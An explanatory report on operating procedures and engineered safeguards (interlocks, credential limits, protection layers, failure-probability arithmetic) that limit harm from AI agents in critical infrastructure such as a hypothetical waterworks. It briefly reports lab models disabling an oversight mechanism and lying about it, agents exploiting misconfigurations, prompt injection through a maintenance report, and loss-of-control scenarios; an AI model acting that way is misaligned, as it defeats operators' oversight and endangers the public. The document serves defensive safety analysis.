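# Operating procedures and technical safeguards in critical infrastructure as limits on harm from advanced AI

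## How an AI system's actions become physical harm, and where they can be stopped

Critical infrastructure is the set of systems that a society depends on, such as electricity, water, transport, chemicals and banking. The United States counts sixteen sectors of it. The organisations that run these systems have always had to deal with dangerous machinery and fallible people, and over the decades they have developed many devices and working rules to do so, such as valves that open automatically when pressure climbs too high, second signatures on large payments, and halts in trading when prices fall too fast. Many of these measures work the same way whoever gives the dangerous order, which is why they interest people who study the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Because an AI system is software, it can do large-scale physical harm only through something else, such as a pump,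 a power grid or a supplier of biological materials. A harmful command to a pump is much less dangerous if the pump cannot deliver a harmful dose.

An *external safeguard* is a procedure or device outside an AI model that limits what the model's actions can cause. A *model-side control* is a measure applied to the model itself, such as training, refusals or filters on its output. For example, a chatbot's refusal to explain how to poison a town's water is a model-side control, while a dosing pump too small to poison the town is an external safeguard.

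Usage of the term "external safeguards" varies. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence with over 100 expert contributors, uses it for the monitoring and control that a deployer adds around a running model, including content filters. But content filters belong with the model-side controls, because they work by checking what the model has written.

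### Operational technology and the Purdue model

*Operational technology* (OT), the computers and devices that monitor and control physical equipment, connects computer networks to physical processes. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), applies the term to factory and power-station controls, and also to lifts, door locks and railway signalling when a programmable system runs them.

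The basic unit of an industrial control system is the control loop. A sensor measures a physical property, such as the chlorine level in a water main, and sends the reading to a controller. The controller compares the reading with a target value, called the set point, and calculates a correction. An actuator, such as a valve, switch or motor, makes the correction, and the sensor measures again. The loop repeats every few milliseconds in some processes and every few minutes in others.

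In many plants the controller is a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer that runs the same short program over and over. People supervise it through operator screens, called human-machine interfaces, which display the state of the process and let an operator change the set points. Where the equipment is spread over a wide area, as in a water network or a pipeline, a central supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) system collects the readings and sends out the commands. A harmful command can therefore look ordinary, since it may be only a new set point, in the correct format, from an account that sends set points every day.

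OT was once hard to reach from outside. According to NIST, early systems stood alone and ran their own protocols on specialised hardware. OT lost much of this isolation as operators connected systems to business networks, opened them to remote maintenance and built newer ones from standard computers.

The Purdue model, the usual way to map a plant's machines, sorts them into levels by their distance from the physical process. CISA and ASD's ACSC, the US and Australian governments' cyber security agencies, use it in their joint guidance on AI in operational technology (OT).

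| Level | What belongs there | In a waterworks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Field devices: sensors and actuators | Chlorine probe, dosing pump, valves |
| 1 | Local controllers | The PLC that runs the dosing pump |
| 2 | Supervision of a single process | Operator screen for the treatment line, SCADA |
| 3 | Supervision of the whole site | Store of past readings, maintenance planning |
| 4 and 5 | Business and corporate networks | Email, billing, purchasing |

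According to the two agencies, predictive models in today's plants, which spot a failing bearing or an odd reading, typically run at levels 0 to 3, while large language models typically run at levels 4 and 5, sometimes with data exported from the plant.

### The path from a decision to a dose

A hypothetical waterworks serves a town of 30,000 people. It draws water from a river, filters it, and adds chlorine to kill germs and caustic soda to make the water less corrosive to the pipes. Too little chlorine can leave disease-causing germs in the water, and a large excess of either chemical can injure people. The utility has an AI agent, an AI system that can act through software tools as well as produce text. The agent runs on a server in the office network, at level 4. It reads the flow and water-quality data and proposes doses. At first, an operator reviews each proposal and types it in. Later,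 the utility gives the agent its own account on the SCADA system, at level 2, so it can set doses itself while the operator watches.

Suppose the agent chooses a dose of caustic soda that is ten times too high. Several things still have to happen before anyone gets hurt, and each is a chance to prevent the harm.

1. **Decision.** The model produces the wrong figure. Training, refusals and output filters act at this point.
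2. **Access.** The agent needs a route to the control system, which means a network connection and an account that the system accepts. Separated networks and restricted credentials act here.
3. **Command.** The new set point goes to the controller. A rule may require a second person to approve it, or the controller may reject any value outside a fixed range.
4. **Equipment.** The pump speeds up. An interlock, a device that makes a dangerous action impossible or stops it automatically whatever the controller commands, can cut the pump's power. The pump's own capacity also caps the flow.
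5. **Harm.** The water passes through a storage tank on its way to the town. If a test catches the fault in time, staff can close the outlet or warn people not to drink.

Model-side controls act only at the first point, and all later controls are external. The later points have the advantage of being few. Many different mistakes or schemes could end in a bad dose, but all of them have to go through the same pump. The disadvantage is that controls at these points use very little information about the situation. A cap on the pump would block a high dose whether it was foolish or made necessary by dirty floodwater, so engineers have to set the cap high enough for the worst week of the year. The cap also does nothing to stop an agent from setting the chlorine too low. Switching the pump off is the safe response to an overdose of caustic soda, but it is dangerous if the pump disinfects the water.

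In other industries, something else takes the place of the equipment on this path. In a payment network it is the system that settles transfers, and in biology it may be a company that manufactures DNA to order. Bengio and colleagues list screening DNA orders among the measures that could blunt an AI-enabled biological attack.

### Three ways in which AI becomes the source of danger

The simplest case is an AI system inside the plant that makes a mistake. A sensor may foul and feed the model false readings, or the river may change so that the incoming water no longer resembles the model's training data. It is hard to establish how common such systems are. *Securing Critical Infrastructure in the Age of AI* (Crichton, Ji and colleagues, 2024) reviewed US government reports on the financial, energy and water sectors for a workshop at Georgetown University. It found no explicit example of generative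 AI, the kind that produces text or code, in OT, although energy companies were considering it for real-time control with a person in the loop. The reports often didn't specify which kind of AI they meant, so this is weak evidence that generative AI was absent from OT, even in 2024. Government advice has been cautious since then. CISA and ASD's ACSC hold that language models almost certainly should not make decisions about *functional safety*, the freedom from physical harm that depends on equipment responding correctly.

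People can also use AI to attack a plant from outside. Sabin (2026), in *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems*, reports a test in which researchers at the industrial security company Frenos gave ten AI models information about possible targets and asked them to work out the steps of an attack. The test included 2,520 attempts at a complete plan. Three of the models succeeded about nine times in ten. Three that the researchers classed as frontier models succeeded only 17.9% to 31.9% of the time, so general ability was a poor guide to the result. Frenos did not name the models, which makes the spread hard to interpret, and the scores measure planning, not execution. They may understate what an attacker could achieve, since the researchers used a fairly simple set-up to guide the models. Even a failed attack can do damage, because industrial equipment can react badly to unexpected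 network traffic.

CISA told organisations on 30 November 2026 that AI attack tools increase the speed and scale of attacks but use the same techniques against the same weaknesses, according to Zurier (2026), *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks*. *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), a study by GAO, the US Congress's audit office, gives examples from industry reporting that fit this view. In one, from February 2026, a low-skilled attacker used commercial AI services and stolen passwords to break into devices whose owners had never switched on a second login step. If CISA is right, safeguards that block a technique should continue to block it. Safeguards that need a person to react in time would be less reliable, and small waterworks could no longer count on attackers not bothering with them.

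Finally, an agent may do something that no one told it to do. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), from the US agencies NIST, CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA), calls it a *control incident* when an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that breach its operator's limits or oversight. A control incident is defined by its source, the AI, whereas a cybersecurity incident is defined by its target, a computer system or its information. An event can therefore be both, as when an agent breaks into another company's network unasked. A control incident need not be digital or involve a break-in, and the agencies give the unauthorised movement of physical actuators as an example.

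*Loss of control* is the extreme form, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. (Plant engineers use the same phrase when an operator can no longer command the equipment.) Some experts find the extreme form implausible, and others think it could end in human extinction. Bengio and colleagues judged that AI systems did not yet have the necessary capabilities. But their evidence ran only to December 2025, and they reported that the length of task agents can complete alone had been doubling roughly every seven months, so the judgement may soon be out of date. They name three conditions for loss of control: the AI has the capability to undermine control, it tends to use that capability, and people have deployed it where it has the opportunity. External safeguards mainly affect opportunity, which depends on how critical the surrounding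 systems are and on the AI's access and permissions.

The dosing pump responds identically to a mistaken forecast, a human attacker and an agent that departs from its instructions. The cases differ in how much effort goes into getting around the safeguards. A mistaken forecast involves no such effort, while a human attacker looks for a way around an interlock but has to get into the network first. The agent already has a working account inside the network, and NIST, NSA and CISA advise organisations to expect agents to find and exploit misconfigurations frequently. The cases can also overlap. If an attacker hides instructions in a maintenance report and the waterworks agent follows them, the agencies treat the agent's actions as instructed, so the event is an outside attack even though the utility's own system issued the command.

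### Hard cases at the boundary

Controls are better classified by whether they limit what the model produces or what its output can do. Classifying them by whether the AI company or the utility operates them soon leads to mistakes.

A sandbox is a closed computing environment in which a model can run programs without reaching anything outside it. It restricts the model's effects without changing the model, so it is an external safeguard even when the model's developer runs it. Bengio and colleagues point out that sandboxing does not suit applications where the system has to act directly in the world. An agent with authority to set doses is, to that extent, outside the sandbox.

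An output filter that the utility runs is harder to classify, because it can be a model-side or an external control depending on what it checks. If it reads the agent's text for signs of harmful content, it is a model-side control, whoever owns the server, because it depends on recognising danger in the model's words, and a model may express the same thing in other words. A filter that only compares the proposed dose with a fixed maximum is an external control, even if it runs on the same machine, because it limits the command itself.

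A limit on the agent's credentials is external too. The control system refuses any request that the account lacks permission to make, whatever the agent's reasons. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend giving agents only the access their task requires and, where possible, restricting network connections to an approved list. In August 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre similarly urged sandboxing, oversight and tight access controls for agents (Mascellino, 2026, *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*). Credential limits work only as long as the agent cannot obtain somebody else's password.

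Sandboxes and credential limits restrict only the agent they are applied to, so they do not stop an attacker who uses a different model. A maximum dose that engineers have fixed in the pump's controller applies to the agent, the attacker and the human operator.

### Why external safeguards attract interest

Safeguards such as interlocks are appealing largely because they work even when no one knows what a model is aiming at, as is often the case. Bengio and colleagues describe laboratory experiments in which models told to achieve a goal at all costs disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about having done so. They also report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence than it used to be. Interlocks may still be less effective against a capable system, which may find a gap that no accident would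 have exposed.

External safeguards also protect against AI models that have not been made safe. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model and remove its safety training, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Bengio and colleagues estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by less than a year. In the Frenos test that Sabin describes, the strongest foreign open-weight model completed 36.2% of its attack plans, while three models that the researchers placed at the frontier each completed less than a third. The strongest American open-weight model completed 5.2%. A water utility cannot control which model an attacker uses, and a developer's safety work protects the utility only from that developer's own models.

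The *International AI Safety Report* describes the controls built into models as imperfect, even when developers take care. People can still sometimes obtain harmful output by rephrasing a request or breaking it into harmless-looking steps. One public effort collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models. Developers have made progress, and the success rate of one important type of attack, planting hidden instructions in material that a model reads, has been falling, but Bengio and colleagues still call it relatively high. They describe layers of imperfect controls rather than a single remedy, with stronger infrastructure among the outer layers in case the inner ones fail. They found little concrete evidence of how well those outer layers work against AI, and their examples come from dangers that didn't involve AI.

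## How much authority an AI system is given inside a plant

When the utility gave the waterworks agent its own account on the SCADA system, the model stayed the same, but its mistakes could now affect the water without a person acting on them first. Limiting an AI system's authority is probably the cheapest external safeguard, since it consists mostly of withholding permissions. It also comes before the others, because a plant's owner decides what the agent may do before the agent does anything.

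### Four degrees of authority

In a 2022 draft on AI in nuclear operations, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission used four levels of AI authority, from human decision-making at level 1 to fully autonomous machines at level 4, according to Nextgov's *Regulatory Agency Issues First Document Addressing AI in Nuclear Operations* (2022). Defining levels by what the AI system can change in the plant helps in judging how much harm an error could do.

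| Degree of authority | What the waterworks agent can do | Its worst error |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only advice | Read the plant's data and forecast, for example, that the river will turn cloudy tonight | A false forecast or a missed warning that misleads the operator |
| Proposals that a person carries out | Work out an exact dose for the operator to type in | A harmful dose that the operator enters without noticing |
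| Control within fixed bounds | Set doses itself, between limits it cannot change | The most harmful combination of permitted doses, for as long as nobody notices |
| Power to rewrite control logic | Change the program in the PLC, including the limits | Any dose the pumps can deliver, perhaps with the alarms disabled too |

A person still has to act on both advice and proposals, but a proposal leaves them less to work out. An operator who has to choose a dose from a forecast may realise that the forecast makes no sense. If the agent proposes the dose, the operator can simply copy it, and many probably will after some months of good doses.

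Bounds are effective against gross errors. If the usual dose of caustic soda is 10 milligrams per litre and the engineers let the agent choose anything from 5 to 20, the agent can at most double the dose, so a tenfold overdose is impossible. But a dose within its bounds can still be unsafe, for example if the agent holds chlorine at its minimum during the dirtiest week of the year. Limiting only the size of each change to 10% would still allow an almost tenfold overdose after 24 consecutive increases.

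An AI system with a short list of permitted actions can still be allowed to take a drastic one. *Turn it off and on again, but for critical infrastructure* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a research agent that responds to intrusions in operational technology. The agent reads six counts of network traffic and decides whether to reboot a live industrial process, so a false alarm could interrupt production.

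An agent that can rewrite control logic can remove its own bounds, so operators can no longer rely on those bounds to judge how bad an error could be. Its mistakes also last longer. If the utility disconnects an agent that only sets doses, an operator can restore the old doses, but a faulty program stays in the controller after the agent is disconnected, until somebody finds it. With this much authority, the remaining protection comes from things the agent cannot reprogram, such as the size of the pump or an independent interlock.

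An agent's access determines its place on this scale, whatever its assigned role. An agent that a utility has told only to give advice can still rewrite control logic if it runs under an engineer's login.

### Deployment context, affordances and permissions

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, proposed a more general way to decide how much authority to grant. Their framework covers three factors, all outside the model. The *deployment context* combines the system's purpose with the environment it works in. An army might use one system to transliterate archive documents and another to help select targets. Both work in the same environment, but only the targeting system is in a high-stakes context. *Affordances* are the resources and opportunities the system has for affecting the world, such as internet access or the ability to run code.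 *Permissions* are the system's authorisations to use its affordances. For instance, a system may be able to reach a social media site and have permission to read posts but not to publish any.

At the waterworks, the context is dosing drinking water, the affordance is a network route to the SCADA system and an account on that system, and the permission is the right to change two set points. Withdrawing either the affordance or the permission would prevent a bad dose, but withdrawing the affordance is more reliable because a permission is a setting that anyone with the right password can change.

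Stix and colleagues count critical infrastructure as a high-stakes context. Malfunctions there can have severe effects, and complexity and short reaction times make one failure more likely to set off others. They don't conclude that AI should be kept out of it altogether, though they would reject some uses, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, whatever the benefits.

The framework is presented as usable now because it mostly avoids questions that researchers have not settled. Researchers don't agree on which capabilities an AI system would need to cause a loss of control, what those capabilities consist of, or at what level they become dangerous. They disagree, for example, about whether a system would have to be able to copy itself. They also have no accepted way to judge several moderate capabilities in combination. A utility doesn't need these answers to list what its agent can reach.

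For permissions, the framework relies on *least privilege*, the long-established security principle that a user or program should have only the access its task requires. The waterworks agent needs to read flow and water quality and to write two set points, but it doesn't need to change alarm limits, load programs into controllers or create accounts. For affordances, Stix and colleagues advise operators to ask first whether the task requires the affordance, then to consider every action it would make possible and use permissions to rule out as many harmful ones as they can.

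This is practical for a set point, which allows only a range of doses, but much less so for the ability to run arbitrary code, because nobody can list everything that code might do. The principle also depends on a narrow description of the task. Keeping the chlorine level steady requires very little access, while keeping the plant running could justify almost any. Excess access is also a leading concern in official advice. According to TechInformed, the guidance on AI agents in critical infrastructure that NSA (2026) issued with Australian and other agencies puts privilege first among its five areas of risk.

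Stix and colleagues acknowledge two limits to these restrictions. The restrictions make an AI system less useful, so the economic and strategic incentives to loosen them will grow as systems improve. More advanced systems may also persuade people to grant them more access, or get around the restrictions in ways nobody foresees. Stix and colleagues write in their summary, *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Apollo Research, 2025), that society will probably reach a "state of vulnerability", in which some system has, or could obtain, enough access and capability for a single malfunction to lead to loss of control. Their argument is theoretical, and they don't estimate the probability or measure how much their restrictions reduce the risk. The case for the restrictions is strongest for ordinary errors, where the agent is not trying to get past them.

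### The December 2025 guidance for industrial plants

The most detailed official advice on authority inside plants comes from nine agencies in seven countries, among them CISA and ASD's ACSC. They published it on 3 December 2025, according to NSA (2025), and set out four principles:

1. Understand AI, including its particular risks in OT, and train staff to check its output against other evidence, such as a separate sensor or their own senses.
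2. Consider whether a given use in OT is worth the risk, and whether an established technology would do the job.
3. Establish governance: decide who is responsible for what, and test the system on equipment outside the live plant first.
4. Build oversight and failsafe mechanisms into the AI system and the equipment around it.

The agencies illustrate the second principle with a fictional company that wants 30 days' warning of failures in an industrial generator. The AI system would read the generator's records and recommend maintenance. The agencies list the risk that the company might replace equipment too early, which would be expensive but not dangerous. A missed failure would be worse, but the company already faces that risk, and the AI system would not add to it unless the company cancelled other inspections because the system seemed to work. The example shows that the stakes can be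 modest when an AI system only gives read-only advice.

The agencies advise against letting language models make safety decisions because these models can produce plausible but false information. This advice does not extend to every kind of machine learning. According to the same guidance, some modern controllers already run small, pre-trained models for narrow tasks, including maintaining a known safe state. The agencies are wary of any AI that directly influences control, because problems can escalate before operators notice them. They advise operators to limit such control unless a person is in the loop. If an AI system is updating control logic, they want safety thresholds or independent sensor readings to trigger human intervention.

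They also recommend that the plant push data out to the AI system, so that the AI system has no standing access to the plant. The waterworks could send its readings to the office network every minute, and the agent could produce forecasts from them without an account on the SCADA system. A one-way link could enforce this physically. This arrangement suits an agent that only gives advice or makes proposals, but an agent that sets doses itself needs some way to send commands to the control system.

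For AI systems that have control, the agencies tell operators to set thresholds for returning to non-AI systems, for example a minimum level of performance or safety. The waterworks might return dosing to its ordinary control loop whenever measured chlorine stays outside a set range for ten minutes. This works only if the measurement does not depend on the agent and the old control loop is still installed and working. The agencies also warn that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the skills to operate equipment without it.

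Finally, the agencies advise buyers to negotiate supplier contracts that set out when AI features can be switched on or off and that leave the operator in control of the switch. These terms matter because operators can acquire AI without deciding to install it. Some OT devices now come with AI built in, and some of those need an internet connection to work. In a survey of utilities and oil and gas companies that 451 Research conducted for S&P Global (2026), 46% of respondents had obtained AI capabilities as an upgrade or add-on to an existing application, and 45% had obtained them embedded in hardware. All the advice is voluntary, so its effect depends on whether operators follow it.

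### MCAS: authority that grew without a full review

Carefully chosen bounds give little protection if someone later widens them without repeating the safety analysis, as happened with the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) on the Boeing 737 MAX. MCAS was ordinary flight-control software with no AI in it, so the failure didn't depend on a clever or deceptive machine.

The 737 MAX's engines are larger than its predecessor's and mounted higher and further forward. The *737 RTS Summary* (2022) from the FAA, the US aviation regulator, explains that in some manoeuvres, such as the approach to a stall, these engines made the control column feel lighter than regulations allow. MCAS restored the feel by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down.

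In the original design, MCAS acted only at higher speeds and could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, a year before the aircraft's certification, Boeing changed the design because test pilots had found the aircraft handled poorly near a stall at lower speeds. MCAS could now act at those speeds too, and move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees, about four times as far. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Final Committee Report* documents the change. The aircraft had two sensors for the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, but MCAS used only one of them on each flight.

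A single faulty sensor could therefore set MCAS off repeatedly. If the false reading continued, MCAS moved the stabiliser again five seconds after the pilot had corrected it and released the trim switch. Each command moved the stabiliser by a fixed amount regardless of its current position, so the limit applied to each movement and not to the total, like a 10% limit on each change of dose. Over several activations, the stabiliser could tilt too far for the pilots to counter with the control column alone. False readings set off MCAS on Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people in total.

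In December 2015 a Boeing engineer asked colleagues whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In June 2016 a Boeing test pilot found that MCAS was countering his attempts to trim the aircraft, and participants in a review meeting that month concluded that a faulty reading did not justify a redesign. Boeing later told the committee that its experts had expected crews to manage the problem with well-understood techniques. But Boeing had already recorded in 2015 that the failure became catastrophic if a pilot took more than ten seconds to react.

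The regulator's review did not make up for this. Boeing did not submit documents to the FAA detailing the increase in MCAS's power, according to an inspector general's findings reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing failed to fully disclose key changes to 737 Max, report finds* (2020). FAA flight-test staff knew of the change, but key certification engineers did not. Boeing told the House committee that it had informed the FAA about the expanded design on numerous occasions and that FAA personnel had observed it in test flights. Both accounts can be true, since information can reach a regulator without reaching the people who assess the risk. A later audit, DOT OIG's *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, which still resulted in a significant misunderstanding of MCAS.

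Boeing had already built a more restricted MCAS for the Air Force's KC-46 tanker. It used at least two sensors, moved the stabiliser only once per activation and with limited power, and let the pilots switch it off by pulling back on the stick. After the crashes, Boeing kept MCAS on the 737 MAX but gave it much less authority, with limits similar to the tanker's. MCAS now ignores its sensor input if the two sensors differ by more than 5.5 degrees, acts once per event, and stops while the pilots still have enough control to manoeuvre. The FAA also required that safe flight after a stabiliser failure not depend on how quickly the crew carries out an emergency procedure.

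An AI agent's authority could grow in the same way. A waterworks might raise the agent's maximum dose during a flood and never lower it, or a supplier's update might add a new function. Replacing the model with a more capable one also changes what the agent can do with its existing permissions. Stix and colleagues recommend reassessing all three of their factors at set intervals and whenever the risk changes. But someone has to recognise that the risk has changed, and they may have reasons not to. In 2013 Boeing employees agreed to treat MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because emphasising that it was new might bring "greater certification and training impact". Requiring the safety analysis to be reopened after any increase in a bound, however small, would leave less room for that kind of judgement.

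### Competition and the pressure to grant more

Plant operators have commercial reasons to widen an AI agent's authority. If a competitor saves money by letting AI run its process, an operator who limits AI to read-only advice will have trouble defending the extra cost. In *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first*, Lee (2026), who heads the industrial security company Dragos, writes that AI is already moving from supporting roles into the control loop, with boards, executives and investors pushing for it. Lee says this pressure is reducing the time for testing and the scrutiny of new suppliers. Dragos sells monitoring for such plants, so it has an interest in the warning. But among manufacturers in Grant Thornton's 2026 survey, *Manufacturing insights*, 45% named competitive pressure as the main force behind their adoption of AI, and only 7% had a tested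 plan for responding to an AI incident.

Even the usually cautious nuclear industry has become more open to AI. Bye (2026) recalls in *AI and Operational Boundaries* that three years earlier nobody mentioned AI and nuclear power in the same sentence, whereas now even regulators embrace the technology.

It is harder to establish how much authority operators have actually granted. RCR Wireless (2026) reports a survey of more than 1,000 OT decision-makers by Sapio Research and Cisco, which sells the networks that industrial AI systems run on. In the survey, 61% of organisations were running AI in live operations and 20% considered their deployments mature. The uses included process automation as well as quality inspection, maintenance and forecasting, according to TechIntelPro's *Cisco State of Industrial AI Report*. An AI system that inspects products on a live production line may have no control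 over the line, so the 61% figure is weak evidence of how much authority operators have granted.

In the energy survey for S&P Global, about a quarter of the AI projects that companies had funded in the previous year aimed at full autonomy, with the AI acting without human intervention. Another 25% were meant to act on their own under predefined conditions, which resembles control within fixed bounds. These figures describe intentions, and they cover office work as well as plant control, with summarising text the most popular general use. Energy companies were planning for more autonomy than companies in other industries, even though they expected only 43% of their recent projects to pay for themselves within a year.

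One reply to the objection is that AI can provide much of the benefit without much authority. Predictive maintenance and energy demand forecasting were popular uses among the utilities in the S&P Global survey, at 75% and 74%. Both can work with read-only access, so an operator can use them without letting AI control the plant. This reply will be weaker if AI becomes clearly better than conventional controllers at running the process, because the savings will then come from letting AI control it.

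Lee replies that operators should hold AI to the same standards of testing and validation as any other control system, and keep the ability to run without it. That would slow the growth of AI's authority without forbidding it, and would let operators take authority back after a bad experience. Many operators may not be able to run without AI. The technology blog The IT Nerd (2026), in *New report urges stronger OT security*, cites a SANS Institute survey in which only 15% of respondents said their organisations could fully sustain manual operation for more than 48 hours. That figure probably overstates the difficulty for plants that have kept their old automatic controller, because they can switch back to it instead of going fully manual.

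## Protection layers and how their failure probabilities combine

The more authority an AI agent has, the more a plant depends on the safeguards between a bad command and an injury. Engineers assume that any single safeguard will sometimes fail, so they put several in series. Each one is called a *protection layer* and should stop the accident by itself. The strategy is called *defence in depth*. Advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) set out five levels of it for nuclear plants in *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (IAEA, 1996). At the first level, good design and construction keep faults rare. At the second, control systems catch abnormal operation early. If that fails, safety systems at the third level deal with the accidents that the designers planned for, and further measures at the fourth limit any that go beyond the plan. The fifth level is emergency response outside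 the site.

The advisers added that having several layers does not justify running a plant with one missing, though operators may be tempted to treat an extra layer as a spare. If each layer fails one time in ten, a waterworks that runs for a month with two layers instead of three faces ten times its usual risk for that month.

### Layer of protection analysis

Layer of protection analysis (LOPA) puts numbers on this reasoning. Chambers (2020), in *Comparison of a single initiating event verses a multiple initiating event approach*, traces it to the 1990s, when an industry safety centre and several companies, including Dow, developed it for chemical plants. The analyst starts with an initiating event, such as a dangerous command, and estimates how often it happens. Each layer then has a *probability of failure on demand*, the chance that it does not work when it is needed. If the layers are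 independent, the analyst multiplies:

accident frequency = frequency of the initiating event × failure probability of layer 1 × failure probability of layer 2 × …

Suppose the waterworks gets a dangerous dosing command once every ten years, or 0.1 times a year. Three layers can prevent an accident: an operator who responds to an alarm, a device that cuts the pump's power, and a water test that prompts staff to close the storage tank's outlet. If each layer fails one time in ten, the accident rate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001 a year, or one accident every 10,000 years.

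These inputs are conventional. HSE, the British safety regulator where Chambers works, puts the typical chance that an operator fails to act correctly on demand at one in ten, and the best achievable with exceptional care at one in a hundred. It also does not accept claims that an ordinary control system fails dangerously less than once per 100,000 hours, or about once in eleven years. Engineers have no comparable record for AI agents. With the same three layers in place, an agent that gave a dangerous command once a year would raise the accident rate tenfold.

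A hazard usually has more than one cause, and the analyst has to add up how often each one is expected to lead to harm. Chambers works through the overfilling of a petrol tank, using figures typical of the studies that companies submit to the regulator. One cause is that staff open the valves to the wrong tank, which happens once in 200 fillings, or 0.25 times a year at 50 fillings a year. After allowing for three protection layers, the weather and the chance of ignition, Chambers gets six explosions per million years from this cause. All five causes together give about 22, against a target of 0.1. To meet the target, the site needs a further safeguard that fails no more than about once in 220 demands. An analyst who considered only the worst single cause would have accepted one failure in 60 demands. An AI agent that controls a process adds new causes, so layers that were adequate before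 may no longer be.

### Safety integrity levels

Engineers grade automatic safety functions, such as a sensor and valve that shut off a flow, by *safety integrity level* (SIL). The bands below come from *SIL Calculations* (2024), a guide to the international standard IEC 61508 by The 61508 Association, an industry group. The last column applies them to the waterworks, with one safety function as the only protection layer.

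| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Risk reduction | Accidents a year at the waterworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 times | 0.001 to 0.01 |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 times | 0.0001 to 0.001 |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 times | 0.00001 to 0.0001 |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 times | 0.000001 to 0.00001 |

The calculated risk reduction depends heavily on assumptions about testing. The guide's example is a shut-off system with three pressure sensors and two valves, tested once a year. The first calculation gives a risk reduction factor of 777. A larger allowance for faults that the sensors share lowers it to 717, and allowing for faults that the yearly test misses lowers it to 295. All three results are within SIL 2.

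The calculation behind these ratings covers random hardware faults, so it leaves out the chance that somebody reprograms the device. The bands also apply only when demands are rare, which HSE defines as no more than one a year. Above that, engineers rate a system by its dangerous failures per hour. If an AI agent triggered a safeguard every week, the safeguard's original rating would no longer apply.

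### Failures that layers share

Multiplying the layers' failure probabilities is valid only if the failure of one layer doesn't make the next more likely to fail. In Chambers's petrol tank example, the same gauge measures the fuel level and drives the high-level alarm. If the tank overfills because the gauge is stuck, the alarm won't work either, so Chambers doesn't count it as protection against that cause.

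Chambers based the example on the explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot in England in December 2005. According to an analysis by JRC, the European Commission's research centre, a gauge at the depot stuck so often that staff used alarm clocks to time the filling of tanks. When the gauge stuck, the alarms that relied on it were effectively disabled. The depot also had a separate high-level switch, but it was in the wrong position, and the company that installed and maintained it didn't understand how it worked. Although the switch was nominally independent of the gauge, poor understanding of the safety equipment had weakened both.

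A *common-cause failure* is one event or weakness that disables several safeguards together. The usual way to model it is the beta-factor, β, the fraction of a component's failures that have a shared cause. For two identical channels that each fail with probability *p*, the chance that both fail is roughly

βp + ((1 − β)p)²

If each of two channels fails 1% of the time and 5% of those failures are shared, the probability of a shared failure is 0.0005 and the probability that both channels fail independently is about 0.00009. Both channels therefore fail about 0.06% of the time, compared with 0.01% if all failures were independent. In this simple model, adding a third identical channel would only lower the figure to about 0.05%, because most of the total comes from shared failures, which the third channel would not reduce.

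The 5% may be too low. Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015), in *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations. They suggested beta-factors of 11% to 20%, depending on the equipment, compared with 5% to 7% in the industry's handbook. At 12%, their value for shutdown valves, the two channels would fail together about 0.13% of the time. The installations differed widely, and some had no shared failures for certain kinds of equipment, so an average may be too high or too low for any one plant.

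Some events are too large for a beta-factor to describe. The IAEA's advisers warned in 1996 that a fire, flood or earthquake could both cause an accident and disable the means of coping with it. At Fukushima in 2011, according to Nuclear Engineering International, the engineered systems held up remarkably well far beyond the conditions they were designed for, but the tsunami was an overwhelming common cause of failure. In *Application of the Principle of Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (IAEA, 2024), the advisers concluded that defence in depth was still valid but that plants needed to implement it better, including by making its levels more independent.

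### Attackers and repeated attempts

Unlike a tsunami, an attacker looks for the weakest point. Suppose the first layer at the waterworks still fails one time in ten, but whatever defeats it, such as an engineer's stolen password, also makes each later layer fail with probability 0.9. The calculation becomes 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.0081 accidents a year, or about one every 120 years. That is 81 times the earlier rate with the same equipment. The second and third layers, which used to cut the accident rate a hundredfold, now cut it by less than a fifth. The starting frequency is doubtful too, because an attacker decides how often to attack.

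*The application of Defence in Depth in nuclear security* points out that the barriers around a nuclear site are not independent layers in the way that safety levels should be. They detect or delay an intruder, and both functions need a response, because an intruder with enough time gets through every fence if no guards come.

Repeated attempts also raise the chance of success. If an attacker or an agent tries *n* times, and each try has an independent chance *p* of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The three layers at the waterworks all fail together one time in a thousand, so the chance of at least one success in a thousand tries is about 63%. A human intruder would probably give up long before then, but software can easily keep repeating the attempt.

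The 63% figure holds only if the attempts are independent, which is often untrue of hardware. A cut-off device that fails one time in ten usually spends about a tenth of its life broken without anyone knowing. While it works, it may block all thousand attempts, so an attacker would have to keep trying until it broke. Frequent testing shortens the time it stays broken. Attempts against a tired operator or a text filter are closer to independent, because a different hour or different wording may produce a different answer. An attacker who learns from each failure can do better than 63% against either.

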